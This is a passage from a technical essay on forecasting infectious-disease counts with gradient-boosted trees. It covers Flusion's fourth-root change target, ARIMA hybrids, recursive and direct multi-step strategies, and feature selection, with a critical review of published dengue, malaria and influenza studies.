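Each target also weights the data differently. Under squared error, training on differences gives most of the influence to the weeks with the most cases. Log ratios treat a rise from 2 cases to 4 the same as a rise from 200 to 400, although the first may well be chance, so a long quiet season can fill the training data with noise. A log ratio is also undefined when either count is zero, and the usual fix of adding a small constant to every count greatly changes the ratios for those weeks.

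No published study appears to have compared levels, differences and growth rates as targets for boosted trees on epidemic data, so the case for predicting changes rests mainly on the arithmetic above. *Deep COVID-19 Forecasting for Multiple States with Data Augmentation* (2023) reports that, in preliminary experiments with a neural network, predicting the difference from the last observed value was much more accurate than predicting the level. However, its target was cumulative deaths, which are an extreme case because they never fall. *Data‐Driven Machine Learning–Based Forecasting of Dengue in Bangladesh* used differencing to remove the trend before fitting XGBoost to 24 lags.

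### Flusion's target

The fourth root in the table is the transform that Ray and colleagues used in Flusion. Its purpose is to make the noise about equally large in quiet and busy weeks. If a count has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, a transformed count $g(y)$ has a standard deviation of roughly $g'(\mu)\,\sigma$. For a Poisson count $\sigma = \sqrt{\mu}$, and taking the square root gives

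$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{\mu}} \times \sqrt{\mu} = \frac12$$

at every level. If $\sigma$ grows in proportion to $\mu$, the logarithm does the same job. The fourth root suits counts in between, with $\sigma$ proportional to $\mu^{3/4}$, and it accepts zeros.

A transform does not remove the extrapolation limit by itself. Trees trained on the logarithm of the level would still stop at log 400 in the doubling outbreak. Flusion therefore combines the transform with differencing. It prepares the data in these steps:

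1. Divide admissions by the state's population in units of 100,000.
2. Take the fourth root.
3. Divide by the 95th percentile for that location and data source, then subtract the mean for that location and source.
4. Use as the target the value in the week to be forecast minus the last reported value.

Suppose a state of 5 million people reported 100 admissions last week, or 2 per 100,000. The fourth root is 1.189. If the state's 95th percentile on this scale is 1.6, dividing by it gives a scaled value of 0.743. This example omits the mean because it cancels in the difference. A predicted change of +0.1 raises the scaled value to 0.843. Multiplying by 1.6 gives 1.349, and raising that to the fourth power gives 3.31 per 100,000, or 166 admissions.

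The effect of a predicted change depends on the scale and the starting count. The next table shows the forecasts from three starting counts when the trees predict one fixed change per scale, each chosen so that 100 admissions become 166.

| Last week's admissions | Same difference | Same change in fourth root | Same log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 | 24 | 17 |
| 100 | 166 | 166 | 166 |
| 500 | 566 | 706 | 829 |

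If the trees predicted raw differences in admissions, a leaf that mixes quiet and busy weeks would produce absurd forecasts for the quiet ones. When they predict differences in the fourth root instead, one leaf value can work for a wide range of counts. The same value implies slower percentage growth when admissions are already high, much as epidemics slow when they approach a peak.

Scaling by location also lets small and large states share leaves, which matters because Flusion trains on many places and three data sources at once. Dividing by each location's own percentile changes the order of feature values across locations, and splits depend on that order. Applying only the fourth root to the features would have made almost no difference, because it preserves the order.

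Flusion's forecasts are easy to convert back to admissions because it predicts quantiles. Reversing the transformation on the median of the transformed count gives the median of the count, and the same holds for every other quantile, but not for the mean. If 100 and 400 admissions are equally likely, the mean is 250, but averaging their logarithms and converting back gives 200. A forecaster who trains on logarithms with squared error will therefore forecast too low on average, unless they correct for this.

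Ray and colleagues reran the 2023/24 season to test the fourth-root transform. Removing it from their main gradient-boosting model, while keeping the rates, scaling and change target, raised the relative WIS from 0.625 to 0.642 and the MAE of the median from 46.3 to 48.0 admissions. The increase in relative WIS, just under 3%, is small, and another season could reverse it. The 95% intervals contained about 95% of outcomes in both versions. The experiments did not include a version that predicts the level instead of the change, so they did not test the more important decision.

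### Lines in the leaves

Another option is to change the trees themselves. In *LinXGBoost* (2017), each leaf stores the weights of a small linear model instead of one number, so the forecast can keep rising or falling beyond the last cut. *Gradient Boosting With Piece-Wise Linear Regression Trees* (2018) made this fast enough for large data sets, mainly by limiting how many features each leaf's model can use. LightGBM offers linear leaves as an option. In the doubling outbreak, a single leaf with the line $y_{t+1} = 2y_t$ would forecast 800 from raw counts.

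The slope in a small leaf is very uncertain, though. Suppose a leaf contains three weeks with 90, 100 and 110 admissions, and the weeks that followed them had 95, 100 and 105 respectively. The fitted slope is 0.5, and the forecast for a week after 400 admissions is 250. If the last outcome were 125 instead of 105, the slope would be 1.5 and the forecast 557, while a constant leaf's forecast would rise only from 100 to 107. *Fast Linear Model Trees by PILOT* (2023) notes that trees with linear models can make large errors outside the training range. Its algorithm truncates predictions to prevent these errors, which brings back part of the limit that the linear models were meant to remove.

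Pooling many series makes the slopes steadier. *SETAR-Tree* (2022) fits the regressions in its leaves to many series together, with rules for splitting and stopping designed for time series. März and Rasul (2024), in *Forecasting with Hyper-Trees*, go a step further and let boosted trees predict the coefficients of a classical model. For an autoregression with two lags, the forecast is

$$\hat y_t = \theta_1(x_t)\, y_{t-1} + \theta_2(x_t)\, y_{t-2}$$

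where the trees choose $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ from features $x_t$ such as the month or the region. The coefficients stay within the range seen in training, while the forecast can go wherever the recent counts take it. For influenza, the trees might learn a $\theta_1$ above 1 in November and below 1 in February. März and Rasul developed the method with examples such as drugstore sales. No study appears to have tested it, or linear leaves, against ordinary boosted trees on surveillance data.

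### Hybrids with ARIMA

Disease forecasters have more often combined XGBoost with ARIMA or SARIMA. The linear model forecasts the trend and the season, XGBoost predicts the error that the linear model will make, and the forecast is the sum:

$$\hat y_t = \hat y_t^{\text{ARIMA}} + \hat e_t^{\text{XGB}}$$

Under squared error, fitting the trees to ARIMA's residuals is equivalent to starting the boosting from ARIMA's forecast instead of the average. ARIMA can forecast values outside the range of the training data. The trees add a bounded correction, which limits how much they can worsen the forecast.

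Man, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of a SARIMA-XGBoost model for hand, foot, and mouth disease*, built such a hybrid for 15 regions of Xinjiang, China. They fitted SARIMA to monthly cases, trained XGBoost to predict its residuals from four weather variables per region, and tested on data from 2017 and 2018. In Urumqi, the regional capital, the RMSE was 113 cases for the hybrid, 148 for SARIMA and 153 for XGBoost alone. The SARIMA residuals had no significant autocorrelation, so past counts contained little further linear information, but the weather variables gave the trees new information. Forecasts were less accurate in regions with little disease, such as Hotan, where about 73% of months had no cases.

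These gains are open to doubt. The training period covered nine years, or 108 monthly residuals, and the settings for Urumqi allowed up to 4,000 trees of six levels, which is more than enough to memorise the residuals. The residuals also failed a test for a normal distribution, which Man and colleagues took as a possible sign of nonlinear patterns. But counts with occasional large outbreaks would fail the same test even if there were no pattern for the trees to find.

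A smaller test in Shenzhen was less favourable to XGBoost. Song, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of SARIMA and its combined models in predicting the incidence*, used monthly data from 2011 to 2023 on the same disease to forecast January to July 2024. Their hybrids beat plain SARIMA only at more than four months ahead, which covers just three of the seven test months. A hybrid with support vector regression, another machine-learning method, did better overall than the one with XGBoost.

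A different kind of hybrid gives the output of the linear model to XGBoost as extra features. Hussain, Bedi and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid models combining trend and seasonality components with machine learning algorithms*, did this for malaria in Goa, India, where cases had fallen from over 8,000 a year before 2010 to under 1,000. They forecast 2018 and 2019 in two districts, which makes four tests:

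| Model | RMSE, cases per month |
|---|---|
| XGBoost with weather only | 18 to 25 |
| SARIMA | 8 to 17 |
| XGBoost with weather and SARIMA features | 3 to 9 |

XGBoost with weather alone forecast too many cases in most of these tests. It had no feature for the recent level of malaria, so it based its forecast for a rainy July on rainy Julys from years with far more disease. SARIMA followed the decline but forecast too few cases in North Goa in 2019, when cases rose again. The log-ratio model failed in a similar way when the invented outbreak turned. The hybrid received last month's count and two earlier SARIMA errors. Hussain and colleagues did not try XGBoost with last month's count alone, so we don't know how much SARIMA contributed to the gain.

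Some of the reported errors are implausibly small. SARIMA's forecasts for North Goa in 2019 were off by an average of 13 cases a month, and most were too low, so the district must have reported about 13 cases a month or more. A count of 13 varies by three or four cases through chance alone. Yet a hybrid with a support vector machine had an RMSE of 1.1, and XGBoost's RMSE of 3.6 was about as low as possible given that variation. Information about the test months probably leaked into the models. All the weather-based models used the actual weather of the month being forecast, which a health department would not have had. But that cannot fully explain the small errors, because the models that used only weather had this information too.

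Forecasters can also remove the trend and season by smoothing. *A hybrid STL–LightGBM framework with probabilistic forecasting for Influenza A incidence* split monthly Saudi data into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder before using LightGBM. The model did poorly when forecasting post-pandemic months from earlier data. Once the training data included the post-pandemic period, it explained 83% of the variance in the first half of 2025, compared with 99% when reconstructing its training data. Splitting off a trend helps only if forecasters can predict the trend, and the earlier data did not show that influenza would return after two years of near absence.

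März and Rasul add practical objections. Removing trend and season suits series that clearly have them, maintaining a separate linear model for every place is laborious, and fitting these models one by one gives up information the places could share. Training poses another problem, because ARIMA's residuals on its own training data are smaller than its errors on new data and are usually one-step errors. Trees trained on these residuals learn to correct small one-month errors, but then have to correct larger ones several months ahead.

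### Forecasting several weeks ahead

Every target so far has been one step ahead, but planners need forecasts several weeks ahead. The oldest method, the recursive strategy, feeds each forecast back into the model to produce the next, as in the autoregression example in the introduction. *Stratify* (2024) compares it with the direct strategy, which trains a separate model for each horizon using only observed data.

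Errors build up in a recursive forecast because each step starts from the mistakes of the one before. Suppose an outbreak truly grows by a factor of 1.2 a week, and the model estimates 1.3. From 100 cases, it forecasts 130 instead of 120 after one week, which is 8% too high. After four weeks it forecasts 286 instead of 207, which is 38% too high. In general, if the true factor is $\phi$ and the estimate is $\phi + \delta$, the error after $h$ steps from a count $y$ is

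$$\left[(\phi+\delta)^h - \phi^h\right] y \;\approx\; h\,\phi^{h-1}\,\delta\, y$$

*The Granularity Paradox* (2026) describes this as exponential divergence and warns that daily data make it worse than monthly data, because forecasting a year takes 365 steps instead of 12. The warning holds for growing outbreaks, but when both factors are below 1, both forecasts fall towards zero and the error eventually shrinks. With factors of 0.9 and 0.95, the error peaks after about 13 steps.

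With trees, recursion can also create false turning points. The three-leaf tree in the introduction forecast 118 for the week after admissions had risen from 80 to 100. When 118 is fed back in, it counts as another rise, so the second forecast is also 118. The input then shows no rise, so the tree uses a different leaf and forecasts 71 for the third week and every week after. The forecast peaks and falls by 40% because of where the tree's cuts lie, even though the data show no sign of a peak. Hundreds of trees would smooth this out, but small errors can still push a forecast across a cut.

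Feeding a forecast back into the tree can cause another error, even if the tree is exactly right. Suppose last week had 55 admissions and next week will have either 40 or 80, with equal chance. The mean is 60, and feeding 60 into the tree gives 118 for the week after. The correct average for that week is 70, because 40 would lead to 22 and 80 would lead to 118. More data would not remove this error, which comes from putting an average into a nonlinear model. In his section of *Forecasting* (2020), Souhaib Ben Taieb describes this bias as well known and says that forecasters often prefer the direct strategy for nonlinear models.

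Recursion also makes quantiles harder to forecast. Feeding the 90% quantile back into the model four times describes four unusually bad weeks in a row, which is much less likely than one in ten. A recursive model must instead simulate many possible paths, as FluSight's baseline does.

The direct strategy avoids these problems but uses data less efficiently. A model for four weeks ahead has three fewer training rows per series than a model for one week ahead, and in the outbreak with four counts it would have none. If a one-step model is correct, recursion makes better use of the same data. Because the direct strategy fits a separate model for each week, its forecasts can also be inconsistent, rising for week 2, falling for week 3 and rising again for week 4 for no epidemiological reason.

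*Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting* (Green, Day and Abdallah, 2025) shows that recursive forecasts do not always have higher bias and lower variance than direct ones, although textbooks often state this as a rule. Recursion adds no bias of its own with linear models. With nonlinear models, it can raise or lower the bias, depending on the data, because applying the model repeatedly can represent patterns that a single application cannot. The variance of a recursive forecast is the one-step model's variance multiplied by a factor that measures how strongly repeated application amplifies small changes in the fitted parameters. Boosted trees fitted to a short series already have high one-step variance, so recursion has more variance to amplify.

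Some strategies combine the two. The rectify strategy in *Stratify* makes a recursive forecast, then trains one direct model per horizon to correct its errors. If the first model is ARIMA and the correcting models are XGBoost, this is the hybrid described above, except that the trees are trained on errors at the horizon where they will be used.

Flusion's boosted trees use a third method, one model for all horizons with the horizon as a feature. For FluSight's horizon $h$, the target is the change over $h+1$ weeks, since the last report is already a week old. Each past week supplies four rows, one per horizon, with the same recent data but different outcomes. These rows overlap heavily, so they don't contain four times as much information as one. The model can split on the horizon to predict larger changes for later weeks, and it needs no such split for patterns that hold at every horizon.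 A separate model for each combination of 4 horizons and 23 quantiles would make 92 models, whereas Flusion needs 23, one per quantile.

Flusion's linear component made its forecasts recursively and scored worse than the boosted trees, but it also had less training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of recursion. The clearest figures on how recursion affects error come from *Time series analysis of hemorrhagic fever with renal syndrome in mainland China* (Lv, An and colleagues, 2021). XGBoost's MAE in that study was 132 cases a month when each forecast started from real counts and 173 when it started from earlier forecasts. Part of that increase comes from forecasting further ahead, which would also be harder for a direct model.

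## Choosing the inputs

Gradient-boosted trees treat each row of the training table as a separate example, so shuffling the rows leaves the fitted trees unchanged. ARIMA takes the order of the weeks from the series. With trees, the forecaster has to supply order, season and trend as columns, and each added column increases the risk that the trees will fit noise.

### From a series to a table

Suppose a hospital reported 20, 26, 32, 44, 62, 74, 80 and 68 admissions over eight weeks, with Christmas in week 7. The table below arranges these numbers for forecasting one week ahead. The slope is the average weekly change over the latest three values.

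| Forecast made after week | Latest value | One week earlier | Two weeks earlier | Mean of the three | Slope | Weeks from Christmas | Next week's admissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32 | 26 | 20 | 26 | 6 | −4 | 44 |
| 4 | 44 | 32 | 26 | 34 | 9 | −3 | 62 |
| 5 | 62 | 44 | 32 | 46 | 15 | −2 | 74 |
| 6 | 74 | 62 | 44 | 60 | 15 | −1 | 80 |
| 7 | 80 | 74 | 62 | 72 | 9 | 0 | 68 |
| 8 | 68 | 80 | 74 | 74 | −3 | 1 | (to forecast) |

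Eight weeks of data give only five training rows. Weeks 1 and 2 have too little history before them, and the outcome for week 8 has not happened yet. In general, a series of $n$ weeks, with features that reach back over $L$ weeks and a horizon of $h$ weeks, leaves

$$n - (L-1) - h$$

rows. A forecast four weeks ahead would have two rows here. A column for the same week of the previous year costs 52 rows, which is a third of a three-year series. XGBoost accepts missing values, so a forecaster could keep the incomplete early rows. But those gaps occur only at the start of the series, so a split on them would just separate the oldest weeks from the rest.

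Several daily inputs can go into one row in the same way. *Early predicting of hospital admission using machine learning algorithms* (2026) puts the last 14 days of every daily feature side by side and trains a separate XGBoost model for each of the next seven days. With ten daily features, that makes 140 columns. The table doesn't show that Monday's and Tuesday's admissions are from consecutive days, so the trees treat them like any other two columns.

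### Lags, averages and slopes

Lags are the most obvious features, and a linear model needs little else. It can compute last week's change by giving one lag a weight of +1 and the next a weight of −1. A tree splits on one column at a time, so it cannot directly test whether the latest value is higher than the one before. It has to approximate this with a series of splits, such as above 30 now but below 30 before, then above 40 now but below 40 before, and each one divides the rows further. If the table has a column for the change, one split at zero is enough, so people who use boosted trees add such columns even though they contain no new information.

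A rolling mean reduces noise but lags behind changes. The mean of four weeks has half the random variation of a single week, but when admissions rise by 10 a week, the mean is 15 below the latest value.

Ray and colleagues measured level, slope and curvature by fitting a short curve to the last $w$ weeks before each forecast:

$$z_u = \beta_0 + \beta_1 (u-t) + \tfrac12 \beta_2 (u-t)^2 + \varepsilon_u$$

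where $z_u$ is the transformed count in week $u$, $t$ is the latest week and $\varepsilon_u$ is noise. The three coefficients estimate the current level, its weekly change and the rate at which that change is itself changing. For a straight line, $\beta_2$ is left out. Short windows make these estimates very noisy. If each week's value has independent noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the noise in each feature is as follows:

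| Feature | Weeks used | Noise |
|---|---|---|
| Change since last week | 2 | 1.41σ |
| Slope of a straight line | 3 | 0.71σ |
| Slope of a straight line | 5 | 0.32σ |
| Curvature | 4 | 1.00σ |
| Curvature | 6 | 0.33σ |

Flusion used the last four of these. Longer windows give steadier estimates, but a line fitted to the last five weeks gives the average slope around two weeks ago.

In a single hospital or small state, curvature is mostly noise, although it can change sign before a peak. In the example, the weekly rise slowed from 18 to 12 after week 6, a curvature of −6, two weeks before admissions fell. But even with only the minimum variation expected by chance, a curvature computed from three counts of this size has a standard deviation of about 19, so −6 is not evidence of a slowdown. The slope of 15 at the same point is much more reliable, with a standard deviation of about 5.

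All these features depend on the newest, least reliable reports. Washington state first reported 43 influenza admissions for the week ending 7 October 2023 and later corrected the figure to 4. An error like that distorts the latest value, the means, the slopes and the curvature. Ray and colleagues note that they trained Flusion on features computed from past data that hospitals had mostly finished correcting, but it had to forecast from features that included uncorrected reports. They had too little revision history to fix this mismatch.

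### Season, trend and place

Adding a column for the week of the season removes no rows from the training data, and the column's future values are known. With calendar months, December is 12 and January is 1, so a tree can't separate winter from the rest of the year with a single split. Flusion's season begins in early August, so the winter weeks are numbered consecutively.

The main weakness of a season column is that its values rarely repeat. With one past season, each week number occurs once per place, so a tree that splits on it overfits to that season's dates. If influenza peaked in week 22, the trees will predict a fall in week 23 of the next season too.

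A column for the number of weeks from Christmas adds little if the model already has the week of the season, because Christmas falls in nearly the same week every year. A similar column for Lunar New Year adds more, since that holiday can move by about a month. How the column encodes the holiday matters less for trees than for linear models. For Flusion's autoregression, Ray and colleagues had to specify the shape of the holiday peak in advance, with a value of 3 in Christmas week, 2 in the weeks beside it, 1 in the weeks beyond those and 0 otherwise. Their trees received the holiday as a simple count of weeks from Christmas and could isolate the peak with a split on either side.

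A running week number is a poor way to supply a trend because the trees treat next year like the end of this year. It also uniquely identifies each past week, which makes odd weeks easy for the trees to isolate. Recent levels and slopes describe a trend better.

Forecasters can also account for the season by restricting which weeks they train on instead of adding inputs. In *Forecasting Season 2024/25 Summary*, Shemetov and Weber (2025) describe how their group, Delphi at Carnegie Mellon University, forecast US influenza and COVID-19 admissions. The group trained a linear autoregression only on weeks within four weeks of the same point in earlier seasons, which improved its score a lot. Adding more lags helped little. For trees, this restriction would be a serious drawback because it leaves about nine weeks of data per season in each place.

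Location and population columns are useless for a single series because they never change. In a model trained on many places, a yes-or-no column for each location lets the trees treat one state differently from the others. Population needs only one column and orders the states by size, so one split can separate the small states, whose counts are noisier, from the large ones.

### Flusion's 114 features

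Flusion's main boosted-tree model uses most of these feature families:

| Features | Columns |
|---|---|
| Location, one yes-or-no column each | 65 |
| Data source, one yes-or-no column each | 3 |
| State, region or nation | 3 |
| Population | 1 |
| Week of the season | 1 |
| Weeks from Christmas | 1 |
| Horizon | 1 |
| Latest value | 1 |
| Level, slope and curvature from curves over 4 and 6 weeks | 6 |
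| Level and slope from lines over 3 and 5 weeks | 4 |
| Rolling means over 2 and 4 weeks | 2 |
| The previous 13 columns as they stood one and two weeks earlier | 26 |

The last five rows of the table cover 39 input columns, all weighted sums of the same eight weekly values. A linear model that already had the eight lags, like Flusion's autoregression, would gain nothing from these columns. Trees benefit because they can split directly on each sum.

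These features also need a long run of data for every row. A six-week curve from two weeks earlier requires eight weeks of data, so the hospital in the first example would have no training rows. Flusion could use these features because it was trained on many series at once.

Ray and colleagues counted how often the trees split on each feature in the forecasts of 6 January 2024, and averaged the counts over all 23 quantiles and 100 repeated fits. The trees split most often on the week of the season, followed by population, the latest value, the horizon and the distance from Christmas. Next were the measures of level, slope and curvature, along with the columns for data source and for Puerto Rico, where influenza follows a different pattern. The columns for other places ranked near the bottom.

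The split counts in this list do not show which inputs drive influenza. Population does not make admissions rise in January, but the trees can use it in place of the location columns because it has a different value in almost every state. It can also be split at many values, whereas a yes-or-no column can be split only once on any path through a tree. Near-duplicate columns share their splits, so a group of 39 similar columns can be essential even if each has a modest count. Every split also counts equally, whether it makes a tiny correction in the hundredth tree or is the most important split in the first.

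Removing features and refitting the model is a better test of whether they help. Ray and colleagues did this for the columns that measure local level, 21 of the 114 by the table's count. They thought the model might not need these columns because the current level may be a poor guide to what follows in an unusually severe or mild season, and because a model without them might make different errors that would cancel out in an average. Removing them worsened relative WIS by about 12%, from 0.625 to 0.698, and raised the MAE of the median from 46.3 to 52.6 admissions. The model with only slopes and calendar columns still scored better than any other team's model that season.

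In another experiment, Ray and colleagues left out two corrections they had made to the input data. The first scaled up FluSurv-NET's rates to offset early undercounting, by a factor of 5.2 for 2011/12, falling to 1.8 for 2019/20. The second multiplied the share of doctor visits for influenza-like illness by the share of laboratory tests that were positive, to remove other infections. Leaving out both improved relative WIS from 0.625 to 0.600, and they concluded that the corrections were counterproductive.

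One possible reason is that the FluSurv-NET factor is the same for every week of a season, so it cannot change the timing of a rise or a peak. The fourth-root transform also reduces the ratio between the largest and smallest factors to only about 1.3. The test results do vary by week, but they may have added noise. The gain is small and comes from one season, so it does not show that corrections are harmful in general. But making a series a more accurate record of influenza does not necessarily make it better training data.

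### Values that the forecaster will not have

Unlike lags of the disease itself, outside inputs may not be available when the forecaster needs them. Calendar columns and school holidays are known in advance, but next month's rainfall is not. If a disease responds to rain after $k$ weeks, the rain that matters for a forecast $h$ weeks ahead has already fallen only when $k$ is at least $h$, and reporting delays make this condition stricter. Otherwise the forecaster has to predict the rainfall too, and errors in that prediction carry over into the disease forecast. A model trained on observed rainfall will then rely too heavily on the predicted rainfall.

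Flusion's autoregression forecast its Christmas marker from past values instead of using the known date. Ray and colleagues called this "likely not ideal", though the predicted marker was about right near Christmas.

### Weather

Weather is a natural input for dengue forecasts because temperature and humidity affect the mosquitoes that carry the disease, and cases follow with a delay. In *Assessing dengue forecasting methods*, Chen and Moraga (2025) tested weather inputs on weekly cases in Rio de Janeiro from 2016 to 2023. They trained each model on six years of data, forecast up to 12 weeks ahead, then moved the window forward a week and repeated the process through 2022 and 2023. The table shows the MAE in cases per week. SARIMAX is SARIMA with outside inputs, and the lagged versions use temperature and humidity from one to four weeks earlier.

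| Model | 1 week ahead | 4 weeks ahead | 12 weeks ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, cases only | 103 | 215 | 448 |
| XGBoost with weather | 440 | 452 | 465 |
| XGBoost with lagged weather | 413 | 427 | 447 |
| ARIMA, cases only | 78 | 175 | 397 |
| SARIMAX with lagged weather | 82 | 160 | 375 |

Lagged weather modestly improved the linear model's forecasts at four weeks and beyond. Adding weather to XGBoost appears to have made its forecasts much worse. Chen and Moraga suspect that redundant lags caused overfitting, and they did use 5,000 trees without tuning. But the version without weather also had 5,000 trees, and its one-week error was only 103.

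The errors across horizons suggest a different explanation, that the weather versions of the tree models had no recent case counts among their features, much like the weather-only XGBoost that forecast too much malaria in Goa. A model that has last week's cases should forecast next week far better than three months ahead. With weather, XGBoost and the study's random forest, another tree method, were each almost equally bad at both. If so, the result shows that weather is a poor replacement for recent cases, but not how adding weather to recent cases affects the forecast.

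*Planetary Geospatial Foundation Models* (2026) uses a longer list of 15 inputs for monthly dengue forecasts. They are last month's cases, population, a six-month drought index, three versions of an index of El Niño (the Pacific warming that shifts rainfall across the tropics), and minimum temperature, maximum temperature and rainfall for the current month and each of the two before. The main forecasts come from TimesFM, a general forecasting model that Google trained in advance on many other series, and boosted trees correct its errors using numerical summaries of each place. Unlike TimesFM, a boosted-tree model trained from scratch on 108 monthly rows would have to learn forecasting from one disease while handling all 15 inputs. In real use, the current month's weather would also have to come from a weather forecast.

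### Search activity and emergency visits

People often search for their symptoms before they get a test or go to hospital, so searches could give early warning of a rise in cases. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Developing predictive models for COVID-19 positive tests*, using searches on Baidu, China's largest search engine. Their data covered 178 days from November 2022 to April 2023, when China lifted its COVID-19 controls and had one very large wave of infections. Daily positive tests peaked at almost 7 million in December and fell to several thousand by the end of the period.

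From 67 search terms, Chang and colleagues kept the 20 whose correlation with positive tests exceeded 0.9 at some lag of up to ten days. One XGBoost model used searches from the same day as the tests. Another shifted each term by its best lag, which cost ten of the 178 rows. They held back the last three, five or seven days for testing:

| Days in the test | RMSE, same-day searches | RMSE, lagged searches | MAPE, same-day searches | MAPE, lagged searches |
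|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 690 | 804 | 10.5% | 10.0% |
| 5 | 3,526 | 1,192 | 79.4% | 18.6% |
| 7 | 4,488 | 1,832 | 93.2% | 39.8% |

According to the abstract, the lagged version is better at three days, but its MAPE is only slightly lower and its RMSE is 17% higher. At five and seven days, the lagged version is clearly better by both measures. However, each comparison uses a single test period, and the three periods overlap, so the whole table covers the same week in April.

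Most of these forecasts also could not have been made in advance. The same-day version needs searches from the days it forecasts. Lagging the searches makes it possible to forecast seven days ahead, but only with terms that lead the tests by at least seven days. Three of the 20 terms did ("mask" and two names for a Chinese herbal medicine), while "cough" had a lag of zero. The study therefore mostly measures how well searches can estimate current infections, rather than forecast future ones. Such estimates can be useful when testing is slow.

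The high correlations are also weaker evidence than they seem, because in a series with a single wave, anything that rose and fell that winter will correlate strongly with infections. Chang and colleagues selected the terms using the whole period, including the days used to test the model. They also left recent test counts out of the inputs, so the study does not show whether searches improve a model that already includes those counts.

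*Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* (Djorno, Santillana and Yang, 2025) describes problems with search data and methods meant to repair them. Google Trends reports the popularity of a search term on a scale from 0 to 100. It shows a zero whenever searches fall below a privacy threshold, so a term can score zero even when some people searched for it. It also uses a random sample that changes daily, so the same request can return different histories on different days. Changes to Google's methods shift whole series. In early 2024, the number of zeros in the data Djorno and colleagues downloaded rose by about 40%.

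To clean the data, they first grouped rare terms with similar histories and asked Google for their combined popularity. In Tennessee, "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" had zeros in 96%, 63% and 86% of weeks, but the combined series had zeros in only 40%. They then smoothed the noisy series, using only past values at each step, and removed long-term trends. They tested the search data by adding it to an ARIMA model and forecasting US influenza admissions one week ahead between October 2022 and April 2024. The table gives the squared error relative to ARIMA alone.

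| Search data added to ARIMA | National | States |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.54 | 1.22 |
| Grouped | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Grouped and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Grouped, smoothed and detrended | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Raw search data made the forecasts worse than having none, and grouping alone was enough to reverse this. The gains are smaller when measured in admissions rather than squared admissions, since a mean squared error ratio of 0.76 corresponds to an RMSE about 13% lower. The national result is less certain than the state results because one of two significance tests found no significant difference from plain ARIMA. Djorno and colleagues did not test trees, but raw data would probably hurt them too. Trees split the data at fixed values, so when a change in Google's methods raises a series, weeks with the same amount of illness can fall on the other side of a split.

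Emergency department visits are more closely tied to hospital admissions, the quantity being forecast, since some of those patients are admitted. Shemetov and Weber tried them in their linear models alongside Google symptom searches and virus levels in wastewater, and the visits improved the scores most. Some states had no such data, so the team needed a second model for them. When they reran the model with emergency visits on fully corrected data, it generally beat all the others by a good margin. Forecasters didn't have the corrected data at the time, but the result suggests that better estimates of last week's admissions may help more than another outside input.

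### Many columns and few rows

With enough columns, some will fit the past by accident. Suppose one branch of a tree contains eight weeks, four with admissions above the current forecast and four below. A column of random numbers puts the eight weeks in a random order. There are 70 equally likely ways to arrange four high and four low weeks, and in two of them a single cut separates the groups. One useless column therefore has a 3% chance of separating the groups perfectly. The chance that at least one column does so is 44% with 20 unrelated useless columns and over 99.9% with 242.

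*Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* (2026) shows how easily a table reaches that size. It uses XGBoost to forecast weekly US hospital admissions for influenza, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), with a separate model for each disease and horizon. Each model starts with 16 to 21 selected inputs, and adding lags and other calculated values brings the total to between 206 and 254 columns. Many of these columns are near-duplicates, so they offer fewer independent chances than 242 random columns would. Still, a single weekly series takes more than four and a half years to supply 242 rows.

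In such a table, a tree may choose a random input over a useful one. If warm weather usually raises dengue cases but sometimes fails to, temperature might sort six of the eight weeks correctly. A random column that happens to sort all eight has a higher gain, so the tree splits on it instead. Boosting repeats the search in every round, with new residuals and hundreds of new chances for an accidental match. Slowly changing inputs make this worse, because one accidental match between a warm spell and an outbreak can cover ten neighbouring weeks and look like ten separate confirmations.

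As a quick check for this, Chang and colleagues added a column of random numbers and compared its importance with that of the real inputs. Only 12 of their 20 search terms ranked above it, although all 20 had correlations above 0.9. The other eight probably added little to the model, even if they were good predictors that duplicated better ones. The result applies only to the data at hand, and a single random column can rank unusually high or low by chance, so repeating the check with several is safer.

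For a single monthly series of ten years, a reasonable start is the latest count, its recent change, the month and perhaps one outside input whose lag has a biological explanation. Each further column should be kept only if it lowers the error on later data held out from training.

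## Training on one series or on many

To keep a table from having more features than its rows can support, a forecaster can drop columns or add rows. Pooled training adds rows by fitting one model to many places, or to several surveillance systems, together.

Pooling many series gives the trees far more rows to train on. Ray and colleagues trained Flusion's trees only on weeks 10 to 40 of each season, or 31 weeks. A state with one typical season of hospital data has 31 usable rows for each horizon. With LightGBM's default minimum of 20 rows per leaf, a tree couldn't split those rows even once. Stacking the tables of the 50 states, Washington DC, Puerto Rico and the nation gives about 1,600 rows. Ten older seasons of another influenza measure in 50 states would add 15,500.

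The forecaster builds each place's table separately, so that every lag and slope comes from that place's own history, then stacks the tables into one. In Flusion, a forecast for Texas uses recent admissions only from Texas. Ohio's past seasons serve as training examples of what tends to follow a given slope at a given time of year. Ray and colleagues also cut off their two older signals before the 2023/24 season, so they did not have to handle three different reporting delays.

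### What has to be comparable

Pooling works when the same features tend to lead to the same outcome in different places. Differences in size are easy to remove, and Flusion removes most of them by scaling by population and by each location's own 95th percentile. Differences in behaviour are harder to remove. Suppose a certain slope in December usually precedes a further rise of 0.1 in Minnesota but no rise in Hawaii. A leaf that mixes the two states forecasts 0.05, which is wrong for both. The trees can separate the states by splitting on a location column, but each side of the split is then trained on only its own short history again.

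Pooled series must also be aligned by season. Australian influenza peaks in the northern summer, so a forecaster who pools Australian and American data has to shift the week-of-season column for one country by half a year.

A column that identifies the kind of series lets the trees treat groups differently where the data support it. In *Global Models for Time Series Forecasting*, Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2020) tested this by mixing series from four versions of a simulated nonlinear process. Adding a column for the version each series came from lowered LightGBM's error by about 1%. Flusion has such columns for data source and location. The sources don't have to match the target exactly, since Flusion did slightly better without the corrections meant to make its older signals more accurate.

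### Why more series allow a more complex model

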